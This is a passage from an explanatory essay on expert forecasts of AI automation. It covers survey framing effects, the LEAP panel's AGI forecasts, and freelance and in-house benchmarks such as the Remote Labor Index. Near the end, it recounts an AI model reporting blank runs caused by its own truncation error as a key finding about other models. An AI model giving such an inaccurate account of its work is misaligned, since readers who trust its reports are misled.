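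Grace and colleagues also tested the questions on volunteers, who thought aloud as they answered. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* quotes their resulting suspicion that people may count physical work as part of an occupation but not think of it when they hear "task". Someone who imagines only mental tasks would give an earlier date for automating all of them. If this were the main cause of the gap, respondents should have named mostly manual jobs as the last to be automated, but most of the occupations they named are done largely at a desk. They also dated truck driving early and expected surgeons, who need very skilled hands, to become automatable before AI researchers.

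A similar objection applies to explaining the gap by work that people value because a person does it. Both questions told respondents to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human. Some probably didn't follow this instruction, and a few of the 39 answers in the arts and sports category may be jobs of this kind. But computing and mathematics received more than twice as many answers, and hardly anyone values programming because a person does it.

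One reader of the former employee's essay proposed that respondents predict that full automation is far off because it would mean handing control of society to machines, which they would rather not consider. Management's 49 answers fit this idea. But the same reader observed that "all tasks" also includes running companies and governments, so this reluctance should delay both dates.

The evidence is better for the remaining explanation, the series of questions about particular jobs. In 2016, the median answers for the occupation that respondents had just named as one of the last to be automated were 50, 100 and 200 years for the three probabilities. For all occupations, they were 50, 90 and 200 years. Respondents apparently thought of one very hard job and gave roughly its date for the whole economy. The two forecasts also moved together between 2022 and 2023. Among people given fixed probabilities,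 the date for the last-named occupation moved about 32 years earlier and the date for all occupations about 38 years earlier, while the date for HLMI moved only 12 years earlier. The margins of error are wide (5 to 59 years for the last-named occupation), so the match could be partly luck.

People who got the HLMI question in 2016 had no such preparation, because it stood on its own and nobody had to name the hardest task they could think of. The former employee's best guess is that the gap has something to do with what people imagine a "task" to be. They may have pictured something narrow and well specified, but a job also includes duties that nobody has written down. An electrician, for instance, has to work out what a customer really wants, and people might forget to include that when they think about every task.

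The former employee also suggests that people judged "every task" by the example tasks they had seen, most of which were fairly easy. This explanation is less likely for the 2016 round, because Grace and colleagues list the example tasks well after the HLMI question and say they asked the questions in roughly that order.

Researchers could test what causes the gap by asking about all occupations without mentioning any particular job first. If the date moved to around 2050, the cause would be mentioning particular jobs first, but if it stayed near 2116, the word "occupation" would be the more likely cause. Asking the same people about both all tasks and all occupations would also help, because they would have to notice the conflict and decide what they meant.

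### The last of a hundred jobs

Thinking about the hardest job can produce a very late date even when someone expects every single job to become automatable fairly soon. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and each has a random waiting time with a median of 20 years. The waiting times are exponential, which means that a job still out of reach always has the same chance of falling in the next year, however long it has held out. The probability that a given job has fallen by year *t* is

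*F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/20)

If the waiting times are independent, the probability that all 100 have fallen is this number multiplied by itself 100 times:

P(all 100 by year *t*) = [1 − 2^(−*t*/20)]¹⁰⁰

After 20 years, each job has an even chance of having been automated, but the chance that all of them have been is less than one in 10³⁰. Setting the expression equal to one half and solving for *t* gives a median of about 144 years for the last job. A person could therefore, without contradiction, give each job an even chance of being automated within 20 years but not give full automation an even chance until about 144 years.

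The result depends heavily on the assumption that the jobs become automatable independently of one another. If one breakthrough made them all automatable at once, the median time until the last job is automatable would be 20 years. Real jobs are somewhere between these two cases. Programming and mathematics use much of the same technology and have advanced together, while wiring a house also requires hands, which the other two don't.

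The typical answers from 2023 roughly fit this pattern. People who dated every task gave 5, 20 and 50 years for the three probabilities, while a single exponential waiting time with a median of 20 years gives 3, 20 and 66. People who dated every occupation gave 40, 70 and 100 years, while the last of ten independent jobs with a median of 18 years each would give 41, 70 and 118. The first group may have pictured automating a single typical thing, and the second may have pictured waiting for the last of several. This is only a hint, because other curves would fit such round numbers about as well.

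The example still doesn't solve the puzzle, because the date for "every task" also depends on the last item to be automated, and there are far more tasks than occupations. If each of the 100 jobs consisted of 20 tasks of its own, and each task had an independent median of 20 years, the last of the 2,000 tasks would become automatable after about 230 years. The last job would become automatable at the same time, since a job can be automated once its final task can. Anyone who applied this reasoning to both questions would therefore give the same date for both. The reasoning can produce a gap only if people considered the last item when they thought about jobs but not when they thought about tasks.

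The gap probably arose at least in part because the survey made people in the occupations group search for the hardest job, and did nothing comparable with the tasks group. If so, 2047 is too early a forecast for every task, and is closer to a date for machines that can do most of what people do. The 2116 date better reflects the word "all", but it depends on which jobs people thought were hardest.

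### Adamczewski's single curve

People who cite only one date have usually cited the earlier one, for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. He concluded that publishing two forecasts lets people choose the one that suits them, and in 2024 he reanalysed the answers to produce a single curve.

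Adamczewski first replaced the gamma curves in the original analysis, some of which fit people's answers badly, with flexible curves that pass smoothly through all three of each respondent's answers. One respondent had given a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the gamma curve put it at 99.98 percent, reducing the respondent's 10 percent doubt to 0.02 percent.

Next he pooled the answers to both questions. More than twice as many people had answered the question about tasks, so he drew repeatedly from the occupation answers until the two questions had equal weight.

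Finally, for each year he took the median of all the individual probabilities, whereas Grace and colleagues had taken the mean. Suppose five people put the probability of full automation by 2060 at 0, 0, 5, 60 and 95 percent. The two high answers raise the mean to 32 percent, but the median is 5 percent. For a much later date, they might say 10, 80, 97, 100 and 100 percent. The one low answer pulls the mean down to 77 percent, while the median is 97 percent. A median curve therefore starts lower than a mean curve and finishes higher.

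| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation of the original method gives 2110 for all occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

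Pooling the two questions mainly affects the middle of the curve. Adamczewski notes that his method gives about the same even-chance year as the original for either question alone, so the 2073 date comes almost entirely from combining them. Using the median has its largest effect at the ends of the curve. His 80 percent date is earlier than the original date for either question, which averaging the two original curves could not produce. The flexible curves represent individual respondents much better but hardly change the result, presumably because most of the gamma curves were close enough.

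Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it largely for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities for each year or years for each probability. An average of the years would be useless because a few enormous answers would dominate it. The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to very confident forecasts, combining 0.1 and 10 percent into about 1 percent, where the ordinary mean gives about 5. But so many individual curves reach 0 or 100 percent that the combined result would also be pushed to 0 or 100.

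Researchers also disagree more sharply than the median shows. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that people's curves gave for automating all occupations by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100 percent. With answers split this way, the median can jump from low to high within a few decades as a small number of people's probabilities move from one cluster to the other. The steep curve makes researchers appear to agree that full automation will probably arrive between 2048 and 2103, but many of them are nearly certain that it will come earlier or later.

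He deals with this by shading the range that contains the middle half of respondents, which runs from 1 to 60 percent for 2048 and from 25 to 100 percent for 2103. He is most confident about this change, and it is the most useful one because it makes the single curve harder to mistake for a consensus.

It is harder to say whether he should have pooled the questions at all. He argues that the questions describe the same event in different words, and that Grace and colleagues already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions, whose answers also differ widely. He sees no reason to average over that framing effect but not this one.

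But those two versions ask about the same curve, and no sensible reading could make them differ. "Every task" and "every occupation" are equivalent only if respondents take both literally, and many apparently didn't. If one group estimated when machines could do most ordinary work and the other estimated when they could do the hardest job, then 2073 is not an estimate of either. Weighting the groups equally makes sense only for a reader who has no idea which one answered the intended question better. A reader who thinks that the questions about particular jobs made people more careful should lean towards the later date, and one who thinks they merely brought difficult examples to mind should lean towards the earlier one.

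The pooled curve fairly summarizes what researchers said in 2023 when asked in several ways about machines taking over all work, but it is a poor guide to when a particular threshold will be reached. For near-complete automation, the answers about tasks are probably more useful, since a few jobs that are hard to automate would not delay it.

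## The expert panel of 2025 and 2026: all desk work at a limited price

Respondents to the surveys of machine-learning authors had to decide how literally to take "every task". In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, asked a more exact question that covered only desk work and set a maximum price. It asked the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it started in June 2025 to survey the same people repeatedly as the technology changed.

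*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists. The institute aims to survey them every month, and it finished its ninth round, the subject of *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, in June 2026. Not everyone answers every round. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts for the second: 97 policy researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Fewer than a quarter of those who answered were computer scientists, so the panel's "median expert" is not a typical AI researcher. This seems to have made little difference at first, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four kinds of expert in the first three rounds, and few were statistically significant.

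Two comparison groups answer the same questions. In the second round, these were 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in one year of a US government forecasting tournament. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their answers in writing, so they probably thought about each question longer than people who answer a single large survey.

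### Every desk job, but not every task

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI in its eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost.

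The word "every" makes this standard demanding. A system that outperformed almost all accountants, lawyers and programmers would still not meet it if it were only as good as an average diplomat.

The line between physical and non-physical occupations produces some odd results. A cost estimator at an electrical firm has a desk job, so AI must outperform nine out of ten estimators. An electrician who prices her own jobs does some of the same work, but none of it counts, because her occupation is mainly physical.

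The standard is fixed at professionals' performance in 2025. If lawyers do better work in 2035 because they use AI, the system is still compared with the lawyers of 2025. Without this rule, every improvement in AI tools could also raise the standard that AI has to meet.

### Working out the price limit

The limit covers what it costs to run the system, not the cost of training it. Suppose a person costs *w* dollars an hour and needs *h* hours for a piece of work, while a machine costs *c* dollars an hour and needs *m* hours. The machine is cheap enough if

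*c* × *m* ≤ 5 × *w* × *h*

If an estimator costs an employer $40 an hour and takes ten hours to price the wiring of a school, the human cost is $400 and the machine may cost up to $2,000. A machine that worked at the estimator's speed could cost up to $200 an hour. One that finished in an hour could cost up to $2,000 an hour, but one that needed 40 hours, perhaps because it tried many approaches and checked them against each other, could cost only $50 an hour.

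Most employers would not pay $2,000 for work that a person does for $400. The definition requires the system to be for sale, but not to be cost-effective. HLMI, the milestone in the surveys of machine-learning authors, would require the machine to do the work in this example for less than $400.

The difference in price may not change the date much. If the cost of running a system of a given quality halved every year, it would fall from five times the human cost to equal the human cost in 2.3 years. If it fell by a fifth every year, that would take about seven years.

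### An 80 percent chance, and 2050 if it happens

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI in this sense would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median dates were 2039 for a 25 percent chance, 2050 for 50 percent and 2065 for 75 percent. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of arrival before 2100, and their date for a 50 percent chance, on the same assumption, was 2047.

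People who quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI often leave out the condition. Multiplying each figure by 80 percent gives a rough overall forecast:

| By the end of | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| 2050 | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| 2065 | 75 percent | 60 percent |
| 2099 | 100 percent | 80 percent |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, which happens in about 2057 if the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers and may not match any one person's forecast. But it is the better date to compare with 2047 for HLMI, because the HLMI date already allows for people who think the milestone will never come.

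On that comparison, the panel's date for desk work is about ten years later than the machine-learning authors' date for every task. A consistent forecaster should give desk work the earlier date, because it has a narrower scope and a looser price limit. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would meet the panel's standard as soon as someone sold it. The two groups contain different people, so the gap doesn't show that any forecaster was inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues' results suggested that people who are shown only one threshold answer based on a general sense of when AI will match people, and these dates fit that pattern.

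The panel's forecasts are also less precise than a single year suggests. Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in forecasts from the first three rounds to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

The reasons panelists gave in late 2025 for their forecasts about AI companies show one source of disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some thought high share prices and the rush to build data centers were a bubble, while others expected AI agents to improve so much that companies could greatly increase their revenue without hiring. Those who saw a bubble have a reason to expect slower progress once the money runs out, while those who expected much better agents have a reason to expect desk work to become automatable early.

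In both the first and eighth rounds, panelists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute had not asked the AGI question before, so these ratings are the closest measure of how the panel's forecast dates for AGI might have changed.

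### Forecasting what colleagues will say

Panelists estimated when more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, not when it will exist. The institute uses a vote because it needs a way to decide whether an event has happened before it can score its forecasters.

The panel's first round included a similar question. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, at no more than the cost of human labor. The institute then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match. On average, panelists expected 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, which Murphy and colleagues initially misreported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

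In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain the candidate will win.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal calculated how far a panelist's best answer could be from her real belief. Suppose she believes that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. She expects most of her colleagues to recognize it if it happens, and about a fifth of them to choose "rapid" even if it does not. The share she should expect to choose "rapid" is about 35 percent on average, but about 20 percent in the more likely case that progress is not rapid. The institute scored answers by squared error, which favors the average, so her best answer was 35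 percent.

Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster said publicly that he had misread the question, and others probably did too, so it is unclear what the 23 percent measures.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to describe the figure as the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid". Two members of its team, Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger, defended asking about votes, arguing that forecasts must be scorable to show who forecasts well. Karger added that the report's main findings were based on many other questions. Both points are reasonable, but the institute could also have asked panelists directly how likely they thought rapid progress was, as titotal recommended.

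The AGI question avoids the worst of this problem because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree, not the size of the vote. Their answers still combine beliefs about machines with beliefs about colleagues, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2045.

The difference would hardly matter for a clear event. Bouchard gave the example of a volcano, since nearly all volcanologists would agree on whether it had erupted. It may be less clear whether AGI has arrived. One of the report's authors, replying to Bouchard in 2025, mentioned that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, while Bouchard thought it was close to AGI. People who disagree that much about existing systems could easily disagree about whether a future one outperforms the best professionals in every desk job.

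Bouchard originally complained that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option and would push people towards high answers. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and slow household robots can load a dishwasher. Bouchard put the chance of reaching these abilities by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand.

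That estimate has held up poorly for mental work. METR's results now extend well past eight-hour software tasks, and AI's successes in mathematics contradict the slow scenario's assumption that it would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems. The predictions about robots have to be judged separately. Bouchard was still right about the question's design, because none of the scenarios described what someone who expected progress to stop in 2025 believed.

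### The short-range forecasts

Several of the panel's forecasts about particular abilities have already met the facts.

| Subject | When panelists answered | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | November–December 2025 | 14 percent solved in 2026, 33 percent by the end of 2030 | 33 percent soon after the survey closed |
| FrontierMath problems | 2025 | 75 percent solved by 2030 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
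| A Millennium Prize problem | August–September 2025 | 60 percent chance of AI solving one or helping substantially by 2040 | Solved in September 2026 |
| Longest software task done with 80 percent success | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

The panel's programming forecast, which used the LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) test, failed fastest. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the panel's 2030 figure soon after the panelists had answered. The percentages make the miss look more dramatic than it was, because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The median expert had in effect expected two correct answers in 2026 and five by 2030.

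In mathematics, only 23 percent of experts expected AI to reach 90 percent on FrontierMath by 2030. The experts also forecast a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially in solving one, by the end of 2040. A quarter of them put the chance above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent. This forecast is harder to fault than the FrontierMath one, because an event with a 60 percent chance by 2040 may happen early. But if the chance was the same each year, it was only about 6 percent in the first year, when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Riemann hypothesis followed two months later.

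The panel still did better on this question than the machine-learning authors surveyed in December 2024, whose median date for AI solving a long-standing problem was about 2054. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since it is easier to "substantially assist" in solving a problem than to solve it alone.

When the eighth round opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success were 1.5 hours long. Before the round closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, nearly the length that the median expert expected for the end of the year. Experts expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. METR reported in November that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the length at 80 percent success kept growing at that pace after May, it passed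 eight hours in October 2026. METR's figure of 27 hours does not confirm this, because it is for tasks that models complete only half the time.

These forecasts all erred in the same direction. The institute also reports that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters do not seem to have a large advantage on such questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's review of a 2022 contest with 169 participants, found that superforecasters and subject specialists did about equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

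The errors are a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does, but they don't justify subtracting a fixed number of years from 2050. Much desk work lacks the easily checked answers of programming and mathematics, and the panel's standard requires AI to succeed in every desk occupation. The software forecast is the most relevant, because someone who thought day-long tasks were four years away presumably took that into account when estimating when AGI would arrive. The panel also answered the AGI question months before AI first solved a Millennium Prize problem.

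### Economists, company staff and safety leaders

Other groups have answered different questions, so their dates and percentages cannot go on a single scale.

| Group | People | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, October 2025 to February 2026 | 69 | Chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | 61.4 percent on average |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | Year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving | Half of them between about 2032 and 2037 |
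| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | 1,334 | Share of their own working hours AI could do by 2030 | 75 percent on average |
| US adults, August 2026 | 10,980 | Share of their own working hours AI could do by 2030 | 28 percent on average among those with jobs |

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the economists using the same three scenarios as LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary lists three comparison groups: 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The average economist thought it more likely than not that AI would reach at least moderate progress by 2030, which means that AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and that robots wash dishes as quickly as people. Bouchard's objection to the slow scenario applies here too, since respondents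 again had no lower option.

Karger and colleagues told respondents to judge capability separately from adoption, and the economists' other answers show how large a gap they expect between the two. Even if AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, they expect 55 percent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62 percent now. They attribute only about half of that fall to AI. Most economists also expected no great departure from recent trends in economic growth, citing slow adoption, government policy and shortages of infrastructure, among other reasons.

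The study also found more disagreement within each group than between the groups, which makes the gap between Anthropic's staff and the American public more surprising. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, while only 5 percent of US workers expected this of their own jobs. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the averages of 75 and 28 percent.

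The two groups were judging different work. An Anthropic engineer was thinking about programming, while the American sample included truck drivers and people who look after children. Suppose everyone agreed that by 2030 AI could do 75 percent of the hours in jobs like those at Anthropic and 10 percent of the hours in all other jobs. The national average would be 28 percent if about 28 percent of Americans had jobs like those at Anthropic. People with identical views about AI could therefore have produced both averages.

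Of the staff, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The answer does not depend on the respondent's own job, so the two groups had different views, and the mix of jobs can explain only part of the gap.

The safety leaders' answers come from a survey for the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on the most serious risks from AI. Their range of 2032 to 2037 shows how much individuals disagreed about the middle date, while the panel's range of 2039 to 2065 shows how uncertain the typical expert was. The safety survey also used its own definition of AGI, but its middle dates are more than ten years earlier than the panel's, and definitions alone can't explain so large a gap.

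### Why the groups disagree

Selection most likely explains the safety leaders' early dates. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career preparing for it, so such people rarely become leaders in the field. The leaders' dates may still be right, but their agreement is weak evidence, because people who disagreed had mostly chosen other work. AI companies presumably also attract people who expect fast progress.

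Self-interest could also affect staff at AI companies, since those who own shares gain when investors expect rapid progress. But in July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support developing tools to slow this work. People exaggerating to raise the value of their shares would be unlikely to ask for this, although the employees who signed may not be typical.

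Early dates are also common among people who do not work for AI companies. Most of the national security specialists surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expected AGI-like systems within a few years. They may have taken their views from the companies, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

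Inside knowledge is harder to assess. Staff can try systems that their company has not released, such as the OpenAI model that worked through thousands of mathematics problems in October 2026. They also seem to benefit more from the models they use. Of the Anthropic staff, 59 percent said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work. Sacher and colleagues found an about equally strong link in both groups between expecting AI to do more of one's own work and expecting higher unemployment. According to the Korean summary, they think the groups have different experiences of AI, not different theories of the labor market.

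Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found a similar pattern among users of its Claude models. Those who delegated work to Claude most fully expected AI to take over more of their tasks in the next year. They may have learned from experience what AI can do. But people whose work is easy to automate would also delegate more of it. They could be right about their own jobs without knowing anything about other people's.

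In 2025, the forecasts of LEAP's industry members did not stand out from those of its economists and policy researchers, which suggests that inside knowledge and self-interest did not have a strong effect. The Anthropic survey came a year later, after models had improved a great deal, and its comparison group was the general public. Murphy and colleagues had already found that the public expected slower progress than experts of every kind, so part of the gap in the Anthropic survey probably comes from how closely each group follows AI.

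Outsiders have some reason to move towards the insiders' view, because experts and superforecasters have both underestimated what AI would be able to do in recent forecasts. But they should not adopt it fully, because the heads of AI companies were the one group in Todd's comparison that tended to be too optimistic, and the companies' staff know most about software and research, where AI has advanced fastest. They have no similar advantage in judging the work of a diplomat or a school principal, which the panel's definition of AGI also covers.

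## How much paid desk work AI systems can complete

Researchers have tested AI systems on thousands of office tasks, with people who know the work judging the results, though no test covers anything close to the full range of desk jobs in the expert panel's forecast. The most useful of these tests is a set of freelance projects, because people had already been paid to do most of them. In October 2025, the best AI agent (a system that carries out a job in many steps, using software tools) completed 2.5 percent of the projects to a professional standard. By November 2026, the best result was 41.3 percent.

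### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index*, mostly from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had completed an average of 89 jobs each on the site, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 apiece. For each project, the freelancer supplied the brief, any necessary files and the finished product, and reported how long the work took and what it cost. The team collected 550 projects this way, dropped many that were unsuitable as tests, and added about 30 from elsewhere to cover rarer kinds of digital work.

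The largest of the index's 23 categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that built the index with the company Scale AI, shows some of the projects in a 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In one, a client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone. In another, a tree-care company needs a one-minute animated advertisement to accompany a voiceover it has recorded.

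The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large ones, some over 100 hours and some over $10,000, raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000, or a little over $20 an hour.

To score an agent, a judge reads the brief, reviews the professional's work and then the agent's, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good. Three judges examine each result, and the majority decides. Judges have up to 20 minutes and took 11 on average in the first round. If the professional's work has small flaws, judges forgive similar flaws in the agent's. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

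The judges agreed with one another 94 percent of the time, but agreement was easy to reach because nearly everything failed. Judges who rejected every result without looking would have agreed all the time. Two further checks are more reassuring. The team re-examined every result that the judges had accepted, and two of its members judged 50 others afresh and found no good work that had been wrongly rejected.

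### From six projects to ninety-nine

Later scores come from the Center for AI Safety's update and from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page about its newest model. Each percentage below corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240.

| Published | System | Developer | Success rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.8 percent | 2 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 1.7 percent | 4 |
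| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.1 percent | 5 |
| October 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 2.1 percent | 5 |
| October 2025 | Manus | Butterfly Effect | 2.5 percent | 6 |
| 2026 update | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 4.2 percent | 10 |
| 2026 update | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 6.3 percent | 15 |
| 2026 update | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8.3 percent | 20 |
| 2026 update | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 15.8 percent | 38 |
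| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 17.9 percent | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 20.8 percent | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 21.3 percent | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 41.3 percent | 99 |

Part of the early rise came from giving the agents more time, software and money. In 2025 some of the agents had an hour per project, and an attempt cost $2.34 on average. For the three newest models in its update, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The step from 2.5 to 15.8 percent therefore reflects changes in both the models and the set-up. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic lists side by side, is harder to attribute to anything but the model.

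A count of projects also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 animation. The six projects that Manus completed were mostly cheaper ones. Together they were worth $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the total value, which is about half the percentage of projects it completed.

The price of running an agent is a smaller obstacle than the quality of its work. Even Fable 5's limit of $150 was below the median project's cost to the client, and well within the expert panel's definition, which allows up to five times the human cost. But buyers also pay for failed attempts, so at a success rate of 15.8 percent, spending the full $150 each time would cost them about $950 per usable result. They would also need someone to identify the usable results.

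### How the work falls short

Many of the failures in 2025 were crude. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 46 percent of the results they analysed, missing or cut-off parts in 36 percent, corrupted or unusable files in 18 percent, and contradictions between files in 15 percent, with some results counted under more than one fault. For example, a video might last eight seconds instead of the eight minutes requested, or a house might look different from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio and images, such as separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, with some in report writing and interactive charts.

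Newer models' failures take longer to notice. Fable 5's engagement ring looks convincing at first, but the prongs that hold the stone are rounded and unprofessional. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface detail. The Center for AI Safety displayed three of Fable 5's results and thought none would pass as finished work.

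This makes the later scores somewhat less certain than the early ones. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch the fake picture, and could easily miss a wrong dimension in a building plan during a 20-minute inspection. Mazeika and colleagues expected judges to agree less often as the work improved. A real client might have sent back some of Fable 5.2's 99 successes a week later.

### What a freelance brief leaves out

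Mazeika and colleagues ruled out 21 of Upwork's 64 categories before collecting any projects. They wanted projects that one person could finish alone, at a computer, from written instructions. This excluded local photography because it is physical, tutoring because it requires talking to the client, and project management because it requires a team. They also excluded work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that judges can't easily inspect in a browser, such as the parts of a web service that users don't see.

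A broader sample of desk work might have produced a higher score in 2025, because the index excludes back-end web programming, which current models do well, and contains relatively little writing or software. The index doesn't measure how well AI can do the work with clients and teams.

Even within the included categories, the team removed one of the harder parts of the job, which is finding out what the client wants. They made sure that each brief contained everything needed to finish the project, and they told the agents not to ask questions. Real clients often discover what they want only when they see a first version. An architect designing a kitchen for a couple, for example, may spend more effort learning that the two disagree about it than drawing it.

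Freelance projects also end on delivery, and the index excludes open-ended contracts. It therefore doesn't test whether a system can keep track of a client's affairs over years or correct a mistake it made months earlier. A bookkeeper who has kept a company's accounts for ten years, for example, knows why one supplier always gets paid late and has to answer when the tax office queries an old return.

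In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer. He adds that this leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

### The standard expected of staff

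Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, ran a smaller test using its own employees' work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet.

The two best-performing models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models were also not necessarily 65 percent of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements first.

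One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why the missing third matters. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it gave them too little room to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Most of the experiment might have been competent, but a reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion.

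Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. For example, Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart despite having many samples of Epoch's style to follow, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability, met the employee standard on any task.

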